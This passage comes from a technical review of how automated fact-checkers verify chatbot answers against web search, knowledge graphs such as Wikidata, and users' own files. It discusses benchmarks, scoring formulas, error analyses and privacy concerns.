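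False or planted pages are the most dangerous kind of noise, because someone may have written them to be found. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) mentions companies that publish machine-written "best of" lists and put themselves first. Such a company's own page would then support a claim that its product is the best-rated of its kind.

### Machine-written pages in the results

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and collected the web pages the four services cited. A detection program flagged about 16% of the pages as machine-written. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

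The 16% may include accurate evidence, because a machine-written page can be correct and the detector can make mistakes. The figure also describes pages that AI search services cited, which may differ from the results Google gives a fact-checker. But there is reason to expect worse pages among those a program can read. The researchers cite evidence that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages.

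*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, by Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), tests what happens as machine-written pages multiply. The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten Google results for each. A judge model marked only 51.69% of these pages correct, though many of the rest presumably lacked the answer rather than giving a wrong one. The researchers then added up to 20 machine-written pages per question, one at a time, and had a small model answer from the ten highest-ranked pages.

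In the first version of the experiment, GPT-5-nano blended the Google results into new articles, as a content farm might. Once these articles made up 67% of all the pages, they filled about 80% of the top ten places, whether the ranking was done by BM25, a standard method based on shared words, or by a language model. Answer accuracy changed little, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model.

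In the second version, GPT-5-nano wrote articles and replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The language model kept nearly all of these articles out of the top ten. With BM25, they took between 14% and 24% of those places, depending on how many there were, and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The answering model cited almost none of the false pages, which limited the drop in accuracy.

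These questions had known answers, and a claim checker could do worse. A question such as "Who runs Tarnbeck Pumps?" doesn't steer the search toward any particular answer, but a false claim used as a query will closely match any page that repeats it. The blended articles did little harm here, but they are a problem for claim checkers too. Support from eight of ten results is weaker evidence if all eight copied the same original page, so a checker that counts agreeing pages should first check whether they are independent.

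### Testing a checker on a changing web

Tests of a web checker are hard to repeat because search results change. Zhuang cites an earlier study in which searches two months apart shared only 30% of their web addresses, although the verdicts stayed largely the same. When Zhuang repeated one of the PASS-FC tests after two months, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. Individual verdicts may still have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Similarly, in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, a larger collection of pages altered individual answers while barely changing overall accuracy.

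Altered search results may have been a further problem since September 2026. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that Google has been serving altered result pages to programs it suspects of tracking search rankings. One tracking company found altered results on 8.0% of its pages, and another put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Song, Liu, Zhuang and their colleagues all obtained Google's results through an outside service called Serper. If Google treats such services the same way, a checker could receive results that no human user would see.

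A stored collection of pages avoids both problems, and Liu and colleagues published theirs for this reason. The drawback is the larger undecided share in their table. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) warns that a collection built from the pages human annotators used is the most favourable case for a checker, and that scores on it do not carry over to open web search.

Web search can also leak the answer when the test claims come from fact-checking websites such as PolitiFact. A search for one of these claims may return the published fact-check, and the checker can then copy the verdict without weighing any evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* cites work by Glockner and colleagues, who found leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one web-based dataset.

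Researchers therefore filter the results. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk", which left 667 claims with no evidence. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites and all pages published after the claim, because a fact-checker at the time could not have read them.

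The second restriction is debatable. *RAEGNet* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, rejects any page that gives a verdict on the claim but accepts factual evidence that appeared after the claim. This seems the better rule for testing chatbot checkers, since a user who doubts an answer wants the best evidence available today. In real use, a checker should also use any published fact-check it finds. But a high test score that depends on fact-checks is weak evidence of how well the checker will handle most chatbot answers, because professional fact-checkers are unlikely to have investigated such obscure claims as whether a pump manufacturer once made farm machinery.

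## Which claims can a knowledge graph settle?

A knowledge graph can supply a single fact as a triple, whereas a judge has to interpret the pages a search engine returns. The triples connect entities, which are people, places and things. Wikidata, which volunteers and programs maintain, had roughly 118 million entities in August 2025, according to *KGHaluBench* (2026). DBpedia, another large graph, takes its triples from Wikipedia, so finding a fact in both is not independent confirmation.

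To check a claim, a program links the names in it to entities in the graph and fetches the triples around them. It then scores those triples for relevance and gives the highest-scoring ones to a judge.

### One claim, one query

Take the claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". Wikidata gives every entity and relation a number. Curie is Q7186 and "place of birth" is P19. A checker can ask for the birthplace in SPARQL, the query language Wikidata uses:

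```
SELECT ?place WHERE { wd:Q7186 wdt:P19 ?place }
```

The query returns Q270, the identifier for Warsaw, which supports the claim. Because the query doesn't specify a birthplace, the same result would contradict a claim that Curie was born in Paris.

A correct answer depends on linking the name to the right entity. Marie Curie is also the name of a British charity, and if the program linked the name to the charity, the query would return nothing, since a charity has no birthplace. Linking to a different person with the same name would be worse, because the query would return that person's birthplace and the judge would refute a true claim. Gong finds names with a standard language-processing program and looks them up through Wikidata's search. Many names match several entries, so the linker also needs the context of the original answer.

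*ClaimPKG* (2025) points out that the relation has to match too. In the Tarnbeck example, the chatbot wrote that Elin Marsk "is from Aarhus", and the checker reworded this as a claim about her birthplace. If Marsk had been born in Odense but grown up in Aarhus, the graph would contradict the reworded claim but not necessarily what the chatbot wrote.

### Claims that need two steps

*DARE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through a claim that Aaron Boogaard was from Canada and that French is one of the country's languages. The checker needs two triples to settle it, (Aaron Boogaard, placeOfBirth, Canada) and then (Canada, language, French language).

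The DARE system begins by fetching every triple that includes Boogaard. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, keeps the most relevant ones, writes arguments for and against the claim, and scores each side from 0 to 1. With only the birthplace as evidence, the scores were 0.55 for and 0.45 against. Because the gap was smaller than the 0.5 required to stop, DARE fetched the triples around Canada and found the language. The scores then changed to 0.95 for and 0.10 against, and DARE accepted the claim.

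Fetching triples first limits the model to relations that exist in the graph, whereas a model that writes its own query can invent relations. An earlier system that has GPT-4o write the query rejected the Boogaard claim. Li and colleagues attribute this to a failure to translate "from" into a relation, but the query they print uses placeOfBirth, so the exact cause is unclear.

They tested DARE on *FactKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of about 108,000 claims based on DBpedia. The table describes the dataset's five types of claim, following *Fact or Fiction?* (2024), and compares DARE with BERT, an older model that was trained on FactKG but given only the wording of each claim.

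| Type of claim | What it involves | BERT, no evidence | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether an entity has a certain relation at all | 61.84% | 95.23% |
| One-hop | A single triple | 69.64% | 94.44% |
| Negation | A word such as "not" | 63.62% | 88.89% |
| Conjunction | Several facts, often joined by "and" | 63.31% | 87.58% |
| Multi-hop | A chain of triples | 70.06% | 77.28% |

On multi-hop claims, DARE was only seven points more accurate than BERT, which was given no evidence. BERT had probably learned clues from how FactKG words its false claims, while DARE had no examples to learn from. Even so, following a chain of triples is clearly much harder than looking up one.

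FactKG's test conditions are also favourable. Every claim comes with a list of its entities and is either supported or refuted, so the test hardly measures how well a system links entities or handles gaps in the graph.

Longer chains take more work to check because the number of triples grows with each step. DARE's accuracy fell by 15.91 points when the judge received all the neighbouring triples instead of a selection. Gong's system keeps the four most promising branches at each of up to four steps, but one claim can still take 16 graph queries and 21 language-model calls.

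### Sentences or paths

A checker can turn triples into sentences before giving them to a language model. The triple (Crater Lake, located in protected area, Crater Lake National Park) becomes "Crater Lake is located in Crater Lake National Park". The model can read this like any other passage, and a search program can rank it alongside text from other sources. But a long list of such sentences makes it hard to see how the facts connect, and models can lose track of which entity is the subject. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (Adam and Kliegr, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT detected a reversed relation only 30% of the time.

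The alternative is to keep the graph and follow its links from one entity in the claim to another. The resulting path is the evidence, and a program can confirm that every link in it exists. The checker still has to compare the relations on the path with the one in the claim, because a path shows only that two things are connected. For example, a drug and a disease may be linked because the drug treats the disease or because it is dangerous for people who have it.

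Many systems do some of both, following paths to find triples and then writing the triples out for a judge.

### Attributing each claim to triples

*ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) takes this combined approach. The program links the names in a text to Wikidata entities and searches outward from all of them until the paths meet. It allows at most three links between two entities and keeps up to four paths. A fine-tuned language model then splits the text into claims and gives each one a verdict, the triples the verdict is based on and a short explanation.

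One text checked by ClaimVer describes Crater Lake as the main feature of its national park and famous for its deep blue colour and clear water. ClaimVer marked the first claim as supported, citing a triple about the lake's location, and left the second undecided because it had no triple about the water. This division is sensible, but the first verdict is generous because the triple shows only that the lake is in the park, not that it is the main feature.

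Another verdict is not backed by the evidence cited for it. ClaimVer marked the claim that Airbus is based in Blagnac, a suburb of Toulouse, as supported and cited three triples, which state that Airbus Operations is in France, that Airbus Corporate Jets has its headquarters in Toulouse, and that Blagnac is in France. Contrary to the model's explanation, none of them places Airbus in Blagnac or describes Blagnac as a suburb of Toulouse, and two are about related companies rather than Airbus itself. The claim is true, but the model probably supplied the missing facts from its training. A reader who sees the triples can still catch the mistake, which would be hard if ClaimVer showed only the word "supported".

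The test set shows that a graph may leave most claims undecided. It contains 1,677 claims from a collection of answers closely tied to Wikipedia, and Dammu and colleagues kept only texts that mentioned at least two Wikidata entities. The triples supported 316 claims, contradicted 293 and left 1,068 (64%) undecided, according to labels that GPT-4 produced and the researchers checked by hand. The path search may have missed evidence in Wikidata for some of the undecided claims.

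The best model's accuracy was 89.23%, measured only on the 1,031 claims it had extracted word for word as in the reference answers. It therefore matched both the wording and the verdict for about 55% of all the claims.

### What does not fit in a triple

The undecided claims about Crater Lake and Airbus contain details that triples tend to leave out. "Deep blue" and "clear" are matters of degree, and so is Airbus's "significant activity across Europe". A graph could store Airbus's share of the world's jet airliners, but only if it had a relation for market share and someone had entered the figure.

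Narratives are even harder to check against a graph. A graph can hold the year a company began and what it makes, but the triple (Tarnbeck Pumps, product, pumps) doesn't show that the company made farm machinery until 1974. Wikidata can attach details called qualifiers to a statement, such as the year a person received an award. Start and end dates could record the change in Tarnbeck's products or distinguish a current chief executive from a former one. A checker that fetches only the triple misses these dates, and no set of qualifiers would explain why the company switched products.

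Knowledge graphs can store some causal relationships. ClaimVer used a Wikidata fact to reject the claim that vaccines cause autism, but it could not verify whether autism cases had increased. Researchers attribute much of that increase to more testing. A single triple cannot express this kind of explanation because it depends on how several trends relate.

### When a missing triple counts

Knowledge graphs mostly store what is true, so they rarely contain a triple that directly denies a claim. A checker can still use Wikidata to reject the claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris. A person has only one birthplace, and Wikidata lists hers as Warsaw, so the absence of a triple for Paris is evidence against the claim. If Wikidata listed no birthplace for her, that absence would not be evidence.

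Even when a relation has only one answer, a claim and the graph can state it at different levels of detail. The graph in the Boogaard example gives the birthplace as Canada. A claim that named a Canadian city would neither match nor contradict that entry, and the checker would need another step to find out that the city is in Canada.

Awards are different because a person can have any number of them. Wikidata lists many for the Czech president and writer Václav Havel, but if a claimed award is missing from the list, the verdict should be "not enough information", because it may be that nobody has entered it. Chief executives are an intermediate case. A company usually has one at a time but many over the years, so the checker has to compare dates.

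The *closed-world assumption* treats every missing triple as false, while the *open-world assumption* treats it as unknown. A checker should make the closed-world assumption only for relations that allow a single answer or for lists known to be complete. DARE applied this rule less strictly to the Boogaard claim, and part of the initial score of 0.45 against the claim came from not having found the language yet.

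A claim that something has never happened is the easiest to refute. ClaimVer used two triples, including (Boeing 737 MAX, operator, Southwest Airlines), to reject the statement that Southwest Airlines had never operated a Boeing 737, and either triple would have been enough. The absence of such triples could not have confirmed the statement.

### How large are the gaps?

Gong tested Wikidata as the only source on four sets of claims. FEVER claims come from Wikipedia, and HOVER claims require facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. LIAR-New contains political claims, and AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. All the tests used GPT-4o as the language model. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

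| Claims | No evidence | Wikidata only | Web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 55.3% | 72.3% | 79.6% |
| HOVER | 63.8% | 56.3% | 66.2% |
| LIAR-New | 60.1% | 61.8% | 68.9% |
| AVeriTeC | 61.5% | 63.4% | 72.4% |

Wikidata helped considerably on FEVER and barely on the political and real-world claims. On HOVER, the model did better without it. Gaps in the graph are a likely cause of these differences, though the prompts may also have differed between the tests. The judge could answer only "supported" or "refuted", so it may have answered "refuted" when the search returned nothing useful.

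Results from Gong's full system, which searches the web when the graph lacks enough evidence, support the same conclusion. In 83.3% of its errors on LIAR-New, the system had expanded its graph search and still requested web evidence. On FEVER the figure was 29.6%, and the most common problem was that the system reached a verdict too early, from the first triples it found.

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a graph of 38 million triples drawn from a language model's memory. The researchers checked samples against web search results and found that most of the entities missing from Wikidata were verifiable. A name's absence from Wikidata is therefore weak evidence that a model invented it.

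### Medical answers

Specialist graphs can cover a field in more detail. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the Unified Medical Language System, which combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The system has 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships among them. It also links different names for the same thing, so "haemoptysis" matches the American spelling "hemoptysis".

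Their checker, FAITH, has GPT-4o turn a medical answer into triples, such as one stating that a dry cough is a symptom of the lung disease bronchiectasis. It then finds the shortest path between the two entities in the graph and scores the claim:

score = S / (Σ e^(100 × PR) / u + 1/u_last)

S is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the relation in the claim. The sum covers every entity between the two ends of the path. PR measures how central each entity is in the graph, and u measures how closely the relation leading to it is associated with the claimed relation. The final term does the same for the last link.

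Suppose S is 0.8 and every u is 1. A direct link scores 0.8. A path through one specialised entity with a PR of 0.001 scores 0.8/(e^0.1 + 1), or 0.38. A path through a very general entity with a PR of 0.01 scores 0.22. General entities lower the score more because almost anything can be connected through them. The score for the whole answer is the average over its claims.

Zhou and colleagues asked 20 British clinicians, each with at least five years' experience, to rate answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and an official source. FAITH's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.696, higher than any other automatic measure tested. BLEU-4, which counts shared phrases, reached 0.081. But the test used 16 questions with up to three answers each, so at most 48 answers. With 48 independent answers, the 95% interval for FAITH's correlation would run from about 0.51 to 0.82.

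FAITH was less reliable at finding specific errors. The clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they considered less than fully accurate, and FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59. In 83.6% of these answers, the marked claim was among the five lowest-scoring claims. These scores could help a doctor decide what to reread, but FAITH would miss too many errors to replace the doctor.

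The scores also helped decide when to withhold a model's answer. On medical exam questions, withholding GPT-4o's lowest-scoring answers raised its accuracy more than withholding the answers for which the model's own uncertainty was highest.

Gaps in the graph and mistakes in extracting claims are the main weaknesses. FAITH leaves out any claim whose entities it cannot match, so an answer could score well because only its safe statements match entities in the graph. A true claim may get a low score if the graph contains both entities but not the fact connecting them. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the entities or added 20% false links, the results got worse.

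FAITH's similarity measure may also confuse relations with opposite meanings. It compares relations by their vectors, and opposites often have similar vectors because people use them in similar contexts. Medical graphs, for example, use "indication" for a condition that a drug treats and "contraindication" for one that makes the drug unsafe.

### Building a graph and learning to search it

If public graphs have too many gaps, a checker can build its own from text. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *DeLIVeR*, had GPT-4 turn the evidence supplied with three fact-checking datasets into triples. They then trained a language model to write questions for searching the resulting graphs. For each claim, the model writes eight different sets of questions. The system finds the triples closest in meaning to each set and gives the set a reward:

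R = 0.15 × format + 0.60 × variety + 0.25 × accuracy

The format score is 1 if the questions follow the required layout, and the variety score is the share of useful question types they cover, such as who, when and where. The accuracy score depends on whether another model accepts the evidence. Training makes question sets that score above their group's average more likely.

The weights seem questionable because they can lead training to favour a broad search over a successful one. A set with full variety that retrieves bad evidence earns 0.75, while one with half the variety that retrieves good evidence earns 0.70.

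With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system still achieved an F1 of 84.57 on FEVER, 83.73 on the political claims in LIAR and 79.70 on those in PolitiFact, about ten points above the best competing system. Four questions per claim worked best, but using sixteen lowered F1 by less than two points.

These scores don't show that DeLIVeR could find the same evidence in Wikidata, because its graphs came from texts the datasets had already matched to the claims. GPT-4 also introduced errors, and in a manual check of 500 triples, 91.8% were correct as a whole. The researchers then removed entities with fewer than two connections, which reduces noise but could remove the only fact about an obscure person.

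Even with a graph made for the purpose, finding the right triple was the main difficulty. Of 200 wrong verdicts on PolitiFact claims, 48% involved retrieved evidence that did not fit the questions, and 34% involved questions that missed an important part of the claim.

### Checking the graph itself

A public graph can also contain mistakes. Adam and Kliegr looked for Wikidata statements that lacked a reference Wikidata's rules required, and found 53 for Václav Havel alone. They then tried two ways of finding sources for such statements.

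The first is a web search. The program searches Google for the triple, excluding Wikipedia, and takes the top five results. It gives each page to a language model one paragraph at a time and asks whether the paragraph directly proves the statement. For Havel's Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize, it found two pages that were about later winners but mentioned Havel. The search took about 15 seconds.

The second way starts from the subject's Wikipedia article. The program looks for a paragraph that supports the statement, follows that paragraph's references and checks the original sources. This yields fewer candidates and took more than 24 minutes for five statements about bioluminescence. But Wikipedia has rules about which sources editors may cite. Each Wikidata entry also links to its own article, so the program is less likely to confuse two people with the same name.

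Both ways can produce doubtful support. The evidence for Havel's Concordia Prize was a list of awards on a birth-chart page from an astrology site, which seems to have copied the list from Wikidata. If so, Wikidata's data was checked against a copy of itself. In the bioluminescence test, the model accepted that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence based on a passage that, according to the model's explanation, did not mention phosphorescence.

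Adam and Kliegr ran a larger test on 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones, which they made by swapping in a different object. Llama 3 70B compared each statement with a research abstract. When it found support, it was right 88% of the time, but it found support for only 44% of the true statements. Most of its false approvals were statements that the abstract supported only in part.

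These results suggest that the method is better at finding references than at finding errors. If 5 of 100 Wikidata statements were wrong and the program performed as it did in this test, it would find no support for about 58 of the 100, and about 53 of those 58 would be correct.

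## When should a user's own files decide?

Some facts can be checked only against private files, such as the end date in the utility's contract with Tarnbeck Pumps, a patient's current dose of a drug, one region's sales last quarter or the leave allowance in a staff handbook. A checker that has the right file should follow it, and should not treat an empty web search as evidence against the claim.

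How much weight a file deserves depends on the kind of document. A signed contract sets its own end date, so it can hardly be wrong about that date unless someone has amended it. A patient's record only reports events, so it is good evidence of what a doctor prescribed but weaker evidence of what the patient took. A supplier's brochure gives the supplier's own account of itself.

### From upload to evidence

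Some checkers, such as the service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, take an answer and a list of texts and check the answer against them without a search step. That works for a few pages, but for a folder of contracts, the checker has to extract the text, split it into passages and search them, much as it would with Wikipedia. MEDICO accepts plain text, Word, PDF and Markdown files and ranks their passages alongside evidence from its other sources. But Zhao and colleagues report MEDICO's results only for the web, Wikipedia and the knowledge graph, so they don't show how well it handles uploads.

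User files are messier than Wikipedia articles. A PDF often stores a table as separate pieces of text at fixed positions on the page, and a program may extract them as one long run of numbers. If a passage begins below the header row, the judge receives "412" without the year or the words "thousand euros". Repeating the header with every row prevents this.

A scanned page is an image, so a program must convert it to text. If the program reads 2027 as 2021, the judge will refute a correct end date, and nothing in the extracted text will look wrong. When a verdict depends on a single figure from a scan, the checker should show the user the original image.

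Superseded versions are harder to catch because every document is genuine. Suppose an amendment signed last month extended the Tarnbeck contract to the end of 2028. The old clause still matches the claim almost word for word, while the amendment may only state that a new date replaces the one in clause 3, so a search will probably rank the old clause first. The checker therefore needs each document's date and status, and the date the file was saved is a poor substitute. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors of a financial chatbot in use in South Korea flagged outdated reference documents among its errors.

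### Four ways a claim can stand to the file and the world

A claim can be faithful to a file but factually wrong if the file is out of date. Suppose the utility's employee uploads a brochure that Tarnbeck printed last year. It gives 1974 as the year the company turned to pumps and lists Paul Derry as chief executive.

| Claim (invented) | Brochure | Public evidence | What the checker should report |
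|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnbeck turned to pumps in 1974. | Agrees | Agrees | Supported by both, with a passage from each |
| Tarnbeck turned to pumps in 1984. | Disagrees | Disagrees | Refuted by both, with the correct year |
| Paul Derry is chief executive. | Agrees | Disagrees | Matches the brochure but is out of date, with the date of each source |
| Nadia Okoye is chief executive. | Disagrees | Agrees | Correct today, but the brochure lists Derry |

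The first two cases are easy, although agreement is weaker evidence if Wikipedia took the year from the brochure. In the other two, the right verdict depends on what the user asked. If the employee asked who runs Tarnbeck according to the brochure, the right answer is "Derry". If the employee wants to know whom to write to about renewing the contract, the right answer is "Okoye", even though the employee uploaded the brochure.

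The wording of the request often shows whether the file should decide. A user who asks for a summary, a translation or the contents of "this document" wants an answer that is faithful to the file. If they ask whether a statement is true, or what to do, they want the facts, and the file is only one piece of evidence unless it is the kind of document that determines the fact. When the request is unclear, the checker should give two verdicts, one on whether the output matches the file and one on whether it is true. It should not silently correct a summary, because replacing Derry with Okoye in a summary of the brochure would hide that the brochure is out of date.

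Often only the user's file or only the web has evidence about a claim. If a user's contract supports the claim and the web has nothing on it, the claim is supported. If only the web supports it, the claim is true but doesn't come from the file, and tests of faithfulness count it as an error.

### Financial documents and the strict standard

K-FinHallu applies that strict rule. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write 202 conversations in Korean between a customer and an assistant, based on documents from South Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency. Each question comes with ten retrieved passages of up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then planted errors in the assistant's answers, for example by changing a figure, dropping the word "only" or replacing "credit loan" with "mortgage loan". Human annotators reviewed every planted error. The test has 404 faithful samples and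 404 with an error.

To create some of the errors, the researchers kept a correct answer but replaced its supporting passages with similar ones that lacked the information. They counted the answer as an error, though it was still true, because the assistant should have declined to give it. A bank has good reason to want this rule, since what a model learned in training about a lending regulation may be years old. A customer who only wants to know the regulation would be better served by a note that the answer is right but came from outside the passages.

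Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best untrained judge of whether an answer contained an error, with an F1 of 0.860, and GPT-5 scored 0.823. Both were weaker on refusals, and GPT-5 recognised only 34.6% of justified refusals when justified and unjustified ones had separate labels. A checker with this weakness could reject the statement "the contract gives no notice period" when that is true. Cho and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,624 similar examples with short explanations. It recognised 84.6% of the justified refusals and got 89.6% of all samples right, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5. The training errors came from much the same process as the test errors, which probably helped.

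Some planted errors were facts from the right document that answered a different question. In one case, the question was when monitoring of money-market funds' preparations for a new valuation rule would begin, and the answer gave the date the rule took effect. GPT-5 caught 82% of GPT-4o's errors of this type but only 41% of Gemini's, which were subtler. A checker that splits an answer into claims and ignores the question could easily approve such errors.

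The mix of errors was different in real use. Assessors read 2,265 answers from the deployed chatbot and flagged 960. A closer check of 434 flagged answers confirmed that 224 contained unsupported or contradicted content or mishandled a refusal, which suggests that about 22% of all the answers had such errors. About two thirds of the 224 went beyond the supplied passages, by adding details or by answering when the passages held no answer. Only a fifth contradicted the passages or the earlier conversation.

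### Discharge summaries and the patient's record

A discharge summary tells the next doctor what happened to a patient in hospital, so a wrong dose in it can do direct harm. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *CuraView*, check such summaries against the patient's own record. A language model turns the record's tables and notes into a small knowledge graph for that one patient. For each sentence of the summary, the program retrieves the 20 most similar entities and their neighbours, and a judge assigns one of four grades:

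- **E1**: the record explicitly supports the sentence.
- **E2**: the record supports it indirectly. For example, long-term use of the drug metformin suggests diabetes.
- **E3**: the record contains no support, and the sentence looks suspicious.
- **E4**: the record contradicts the sentence.

Separating E3 from E4 keeps missing evidence apart from contrary evidence. E2 seems generous, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

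Turning tables into a graph introduced new errors. With standard prompts, one patient's graph had 240 entities in seven disconnected pieces, and the patient appeared three times. Only 42% of the entities were accurate. The researchers then told the model to create a single patient, group related blood values into standard panels and merge different names for the same thing. This left 58 entities in one connected graph, and 91% were accurate. The F1 for detecting errors rose from 0.553 to 0.791.

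The study used the records of 250 emergency patients at one American hospital and kept 50 for testing. A program planted errors in the doctors' summaries, such as changing an aspirin dose from 81 mg to 325 mg, and the test covered 1,103 sentences. Training on selected examples raised the F1 score of the model Qwen3-14B from 0.554 to 0.831. The trained model caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its flags were correct.

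This success seems to come mainly from the training, though Ye and colleagues credit the graph with much of it. They compared CuraView with a method that retrieves ordinary text from the same records and uses the larger model Qwen3-Plus as its judge. That method had an F1 of 0.639. With Qwen3-Plus as the judge, CuraView scored 0.658 on contradicted and unsupported sentences together, about two points higher. The trained Qwen3-14B scored 0.823 on the same measure.

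Alarms would also be less reliable in a hospital, where errors are rarer than in the test. By default, the program inserts errors into 40% of sentences. If that was the share in the test, the trained model wrongly flagged about 19% of the sentences without a contradiction. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which 1.47% of the sentences in machine-written clinical summaries were hallucinated. At that error rate, the model would raise about 13 correct alarms and 183 false ones per 1,000 sentences.

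Two of the paper's examples show how checking a statement against a patient's record can fail. CuraView flagged a true statement that a patient had received an intravenous infusion for dehydration, because the discharge instructions only implied the treatment and the procedure records did not list it. For another patient, it missed a change from "chest pain" to "severe chest pain" because the record had no measure of severity. A missing entry would be stronger evidence against a claim that a patient had surgery, because staff should always record operations.

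The researchers also ran CuraView on 25 summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them for supposedly invented facts. No doctor checked these flags. Invented facts were the type of error CuraView was worst at identifying in the main test, with an F1 of 0.111, so some of the 38 may be undocumented treatments like the infusion. As with the Korean chatbot, most of the suspected errors were additions, so CuraView's high score for catching contradictions applies to only a minority of them.

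### How faithful are the models themselves?

The best-known test of faithfulness to a supplied document is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) released with 1,719 examples. Each one gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. An answer passes only if it properly addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support, so a model can't score well by being vague.

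In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues published new scores with updated judges in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The table compares some of these scores with the same models' scores for answering difficult questions from memory and with a search tool.

| Model | Faithful to the document | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
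| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

These models are now about a year old or more, and their successors may do better, though newer models were not always more faithful to the document in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on factual knowledge and was better at search, but its answers stuck to the document less often. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

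One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so the share of unsupported claims can be much lower than the 26% of answers that fail. If every answer had 20 claims, and each claim were independently supported with the same probability, a pass rate of 74.2% would mean that about 98.5% of claims were supported.

The judges make many mistakes too. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published figures imply that people rated 252 of the answers as faithful and 68 as unfaithful. Of the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 unfaithful answers and wrongly rejected 42 faithful ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. The judges' average score for these answers would be 70.3%, compared with 78.8% from the human ratings, so the scores in the table may be several points too low.

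The previous version had the opposite problem, as Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of its three judges, caught only 10 of the 68 unfaithful answers. The top score has fallen since 2024, when it was 83.6%, and part of that fall must come from stricter judging. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) likewise reports that both specially trained detectors and general models struggle to spot unfaithful statements. The paper comes from Vectara, a company that runs its own leaderboard for summaries of supplied articles.

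### Wrong files and circular checks

Even a perfect judge would reproduce any mistakes in the file. Ye and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge summaries in which those written by doctors averaged 1.82 errors and those written by language models averaged 2.91. CuraView's test treats the doctors' original sentences as correct.

Files can also be partisan. If Tarnbeck's brochure calls its pumps the most reliable on the market, a checker should report that Tarnbeck makes this claim, but should not mark the claim as supported. The same applies to a legal brief, a grant application or an employee's account of a dispute. The checker should name the document and its author with the verdict, because the user knows who wrote the file and why, and the checker may not have that information.

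Many chatbots write their answers from the uploaded file, so checking an answer against that file shows only whether the chatbot copied accurately. If the brochure lists Derry as chief executive, the answer "Derry" will pass even if the brochure is wrong. The check is still worth doing because models often fail it, but the brochure can't count as independent confirmation. A file that a chatbot wrote earlier is even less reliable for checking, because it may contain the same made-up claim as the answer.

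### Private facts in public searches

To check a claim on the web, a program has to send it to a search company. MEDICO builds a Google search from the user's question and the chatbot's answer, then sends it through Serper, an outside service. If the answer contains the end date of the Tarnbeck contract, Google and Serper could both receive that date, even though the contract never left the employee's computer. If the file is a medical record, the query could contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

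Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that uploads raise privacy concerns and recommend that users upload open-access files instead of private ones. This is sensible advice for their demonstration system, but it gives up most of the benefit of user files, because a web search could often have found an open-access file anyway. Files such as contracts and patient records are useful because they aren't public.

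A better design would check private claims against the file alone and search the web only for claims about public matters. "Tarnbeck Pumps chief executive" is a fairly harmless query. If a claim mixes the two, such as one about both the new chief executive and the contract's end date, the system has to split it before anything leaves the computer. Removing names is not always enough, because a rare diagnosis and an admission date may together identify a patient. Ye and colleagues warn that the links in a patient's graph can expose personal information even when the source records no longer contain names.

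The judge can also leak information if it runs on another company's servers. Checks through an outside service cost Ye and colleagues about four cents per patient, but they require sending out the patient's record. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model ran on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so a hospital could run the check on site and keep the record there.

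## Does pooling evidence from every source improve the verdict?

A checker can search every source for every claim and pass the combined results to one judge. This avoids having to predict which source has the answer, but it also exposes the judge to noise from all of them. In 2024, the MEDICO system produced much better verdicts with pooled evidence than with its best single source. Later tests with larger judges have been less favourable, ranging from clear gains to losses of about ten percentage points.

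### From four searches to one pool

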